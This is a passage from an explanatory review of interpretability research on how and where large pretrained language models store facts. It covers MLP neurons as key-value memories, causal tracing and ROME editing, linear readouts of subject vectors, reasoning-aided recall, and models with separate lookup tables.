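The last test extends the earlier frozen-MLP test to multiple steps. The earlier test gave good evidence of a selector in one model, although many other solutions exist. In a deeper model, a mixture of tables and trees could give intermediate results, so we would have to run the test separately for different facts and layers.

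Whether we need a unique explanation depends on what we want to use it for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let us control it. Inserting Cleo's vectors changes the answer as intended under either explanation. But to correct the name of Ada's mother everywhere, we have to know whether to change two table entries or 20 stored answers.

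## Can stored facts be found in large pretrained language models?

When researchers train a small transformer on random facts, they know every fact it should hold. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on web text, and a key may pass through dozens of layers before it reaches the matrix that stores its value. Researchers first looked for facts in the single neurons of pretrained models, and later changed hidden vectors or weights and observed the model's answers.

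### Neurons as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They treated each MLP neuron as one memory, with its input vector as the key and its output vector as the value. The model has 65,536 neurons, and they picked ten at random from each layer.

To find out what activates a neuron, the researchers ran the model on every beginning of every sentence in its training data and kept the 25 beginnings that activated the neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned a topic, such as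 television shows.

To find out what a neuron contributes, the researchers compared its output vector with the unembedding vector of every token, then checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that followed the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

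Most of these patterns are not facts. A single neuron also rarely determines a layer's output. A typical input activated 10–50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. These results fit a memory that spreads each association over many neurons better than one with a neuron for each fact, but an MLP that does something other than recall could produce the same results.

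A neuron's role also depends on the attention heads that activate it. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons whose output vectors closely match one token. In GPT-2, one head activated the neuron for "number" in phrases like "peaked at number one", and another activated it in phrases like "passport number". Such clear cases were not typical. GPT-4 described when each head was active, then used the description to predict that head's activity on new prompts. It scored 0.575 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

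*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared MLPs, viewed as key-value memories, with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split hidden vectors into many rarely active features. However, a neuron can be easy to interpret without storing a fact.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden vectors that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

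1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its hidden vectors.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one hidden vector from the first run, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only what MLPs had added at that token, the effect reached 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

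A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result alone doesn't show which layer produced the effect. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the later MLP outputs for the subject's last token fixed at their values from the noisy run. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had little effect, which suggests that those vectors help only if the middle MLPs can process them. Fixing the attention outputs instead made no comparable difference.

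Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact. Their test adds noise only to the subject, so it can miss components that respond to the rest of the prompt. For example, a component that raises the scores of all cities in response to "is in downtown" works normally in the noisy run, so restoring its output changes little.

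### Writing a new fact into a matrix

If a middle MLP is an associative memory, it should be possible to write a new fact into it. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the MLP's output matrix $W$. Here, the key is not a single neuron but the vector of all $m$ neuron activations. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

1. It puts 50 short random texts in front of "The Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token. This average is the key $k_*$.
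2. It searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", while keeping its continuations of "The Space Needle is a" nearly the same.
3. It changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ measures how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

If $C$ is the identity matrix, the change is the outer product of a value and a key. Otherwise, $C$ reduces interference by giving less weight to directions that many keys share. Suppose $k_* = (1, 1)$, another key is $(1, 0)$, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. A plain outer product would move the other key's output by half of the intended change, while using $C$ would move it by only a tenth.

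Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeded if it made the false answer more likely than the true one. They also checked whether the edit held under other wordings and whether related subjects, such as other physicists, kept the original answer.

| GPT-2 XL, 7,500 statements | Edit succeeds | Succeeds in other wordings | Related subjects stay correct |
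|---|---|---|---|
| before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| changing selected neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The results were similar for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Changing selected neurons hardly worked, which again suggests that facts are not confined to a few neurons, although the method may have selected the wrong ones. ROME's edits also worked in only one direction, as we would expect of associations.

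### Why a successful edit doesn't locate the fact

The editing results show that a large model can use an association written into one matrix, but not that the original fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that where tracing locates a fact hardly predicts where an edit works best. The paper also points out that a successful edit doesn't show whether changing that component was necessary, or whether edits work better where tracing finds a stronger effect.

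An edit can change the model's answer at a layer that did not store the original fact, because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 15 adds a vector to the Space Needle's position that gives "Seattle" a score of 1. An edit at layer 10 or layer 20 could add a vector that gives "Paris" a score of 3. The model would then answer "Paris", even if the edited layer had previously held nothing about the Space Needle. ROME makes this kind of solution more likely because it optimises $v_*$ for its effect on the final answer.

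Meng and colleagues' own experiments are a partial reply. Their edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalised best to other wordings at layer 18, close to the peak of the tracing effect. But these results are averages over many facts, and two averages can peak at similar layers even if tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict the best layer for editing it. And if any middle-layer MLP can store any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjecture, we should expect edits to work in several layers.

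The evidence is therefore stronger for the middle layers as a group than for any one of them. It also doesn't come only from editing, since the test that held the MLP outputs fixed left the weights unchanged.

### Three places for one fact

The attention-blocking experiments in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* also used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each tested on about 1,200 prompts that it had answered correctly. Blocking attention to the subject in a few neighbouring middle or upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

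The researchers also looked at what the subject's vector contains by the time attention reads it. They compared the vector at the subject's last token with the unembedding and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This overlap measures related words more than facts. For example, the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included both "Jakarta" and "Bangkok".

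Some of this information is already in the embeddings. Before the first layer, the share of related words for the best token in each name averaged 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J. The researchers removed the updates from ten consecutive layers and found that the early MLPs contributed most of the rest. Attention heads then extracted the answer in about 70% of predictions, and many of these heads stored associations between subjects and answers in their weights.

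A fact such as the Space Needle's location may therefore depend on the embeddings, several MLPs and one or more attention heads. In Meng and colleagues' account, by contrast, middle-layer MLPs recall the fact and attention only copies it.

Model families also differ in how much recall depends on attention and how much on MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) intervened on the two separately and confirmed that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models. In models based on Alibaba's more recent Qwen family, recall depended more on attention. In theory, either part can hold facts, as we saw for one-layer transformers, so we have no reason to expect every model to use the same one. But the Qwen result doesn't prove that the attention weights hold the facts, because intervening on attention can also reduce recall by disrupting heads that only carry information.

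### Reading answers from the subject's vector

If the early layers collect facts about a subject in one vector, a linear readout should be able to recover them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tested this on five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters. The data covered 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and 42 relations in total.

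For each relation and layer, the researchers took the vector at the subject's last token and fitted a linear map from it to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They fitted the map on 80% of the subjects, applied it to the rest, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely it matched the result. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the right answer's rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.53$.

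Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Category | Mean reciprocal rank, input embeddings | Mean reciprocal rank, best layer | Right answer first, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

A language model had compiled these facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test with three of the models on T-REx, a data set that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata. This time they averaged the vectors of all the subject's tokens and used only facts for which the model ranked the answer among its top three predictions. The readout put the right answer first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer.

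On T-REx, the readouts worked best about three quarters of the way through all three models. The best layer varied much more in the main experiment, from a quarter of the way through the model to the last layer. Still, the answers were nearly always easier to read from later layers than from the embeddings, which fits the idea that layers gradually add facts to the subject's vector.

Unlike in the small models, Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test whether changing the subject's vector changes the answer, so these results are only correlations.

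The readout may also rely on general patterns rather than stored facts, for instance that people with French-sounding names tend to speak French. On T-REx, it was correct about 85% of the time for the language a person speaks, but only 30–40% for place of birth. Running it on invented people with similar names would be a useful control. If it predicts their languages with the same confidence, much of the language score comes from the names.

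Another problem is that some prompt templates in the main experiment mention the relation before the subject, as in "The century in which Ada was born is". The vector for "Ada" can then already contain the answer to that question, so a successful readout doesn't show that the vector contains all the answers about her.

Hernandez and colleagues had already found linear maps for relations in 2023. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, these maps led from the subject's vector to the last hidden vector before the answer, which the unembedding then turned into a token. Hernandez and colleagues calculated each map from the derivatives of the model's own computation on a few examples. They did not find a linear map straight to the answer's output vector, but Ravfogel and colleagues did, using more data and a different training objective.

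The newer readout has a stricter target, but it can use any information in the vector. A map calculated from derivatives is closer to what the model does, because it approximates how a small change in the subject's vector would affect the output. Neither map shows which weights put the information in the vector.

### When a question misses a stored fact

A search for a fact usually starts with a prompt that the model answers correctly. Both *Dissecting Recall* and the T-REx experiment selected their facts this way, so we learn little from them about facts that a model stores but can't easily recall.

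The wording of a prompt can stop a model from recalling a fact it has stored. For example, a sentence about Chicago changed GPT-2's answer about the Eiffel Tower. Neutral changes of wording seem to matter less in newer models. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in overall performance in any of 104 tests. Wording could still affect recall of individual facts if improvements on some offset declines on others.

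Whether a fact was common or rare had a larger effect. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. When asked about the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of those from rarely visited pages and 84.6% of those from popular ones.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering helps models recall facts. It used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning, so both conditions used the same weights. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, up to 100 times per question. Most questions asked for a single fact, such as the year someone received an honour.

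For any number of attempts, all three models were more likely to give the right answer at least once when they reasoned first. With many attempts, reasoning nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA-Verified questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once. But a model given many attempts can also succeed by luck. If it guessed at random among 50 possible years, it would get the right one at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. The gain on single attempts is therefore better evidence of recall.

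In Gemini-2.5-Flash, part of the gain came from longer computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." and repeated this sentence until it had the same length:

| Gemini-2.5-Flash, single answers | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| no reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

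Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model to its reasoning mode. Repeating it more improved performance on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,000 tokens, after which performance declined.

The content of the reasoning helps too, especially over many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model wrote while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning over repeated attempts, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. In one case, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal when given a list of the first nine.

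In terms of associative memory, the related facts may supply parts of a key that are missing from the question. But they may also narrow down the possible answers, so the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism. Wrong facts can also lead to wrong answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the facts and the answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

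Calderon and colleagues found evidence that reasoning retrieves stored facts instead of working out new ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not encoded.

Models may still not reason in the best way for recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved their recall, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. Training that rewarded correct answers also improved recall. Testing direct answers therefore underestimates what the weights hold, and even testing with reasoning may miss some of it.

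### Models with a separate lookup table

Facts would be easier to find if the model kept them in a separate table. Engram, a design by DeepSeek, adds such a table to a transformer. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how, at certain layers, the model uses several hash functions to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers. It then fetches the vectors in those rows and maps them to the model's own dimension. The key is therefore a short sequence of tokens, and anyone can calculate its row numbers without studying the model.

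In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the larger Engram model has 39.5 billion parameters, 18.5 billion of them in a lookup table. A smaller version with 27 billion parameters did better on long texts than a model of the same size without a table. This shows that the table is useful, but not that it holds the facts. The row for "Space Needle" could contain "Seattle", or it could only identify the landmark, with the location stored in an MLP. One test would be to delete or swap rows, keep the rest of the model the same, and see which answers change.

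### Predictions tested at this scale

Pretrained models support some of the predictions that researchers have tested in small transformers, but usually with weaker evidence:

| Prediction | Small transformers | Large pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| an outer product can add a new association | holds in theory and in constructed memories | ROME changes single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J |
| a trained matrix contains a known list of pairs | recall probes on the bigram task | no comparable list |
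| capacity grows in proportion to size | holds for random facts | larger models encode more facts, but the rate is unknown |
| a subject's vector contains its answers in linear form | readouts and interventions | readouts only |
| an MLP can select answers for new facts | frozen MLP with new embeddings | no comparable test |
| attention and MLPs can replace each other as storage | models of different shapes, same facts | differences between model families |

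Calderon and colleagues tested Gemma 3 models on 2,150 facts and found that the 1-billion-parameter model had failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. This agrees with the prediction that larger models hold more. To measure bits per parameter, however, we would need to know how much else each model had stored.

Recall probes may be easier to extend to large models, because ROME's first step already produces keys in the form that reaches the MLP's output matrix. We could calculate these keys for thousands of subjects, multiply them by the matrix, and compare the results with the answers' vectors. The values are still difficult, because a middle MLP may write a fact in a form that later layers have to translate. As in small models, we would also have to check that the answer wasn't already in the MLP's input.
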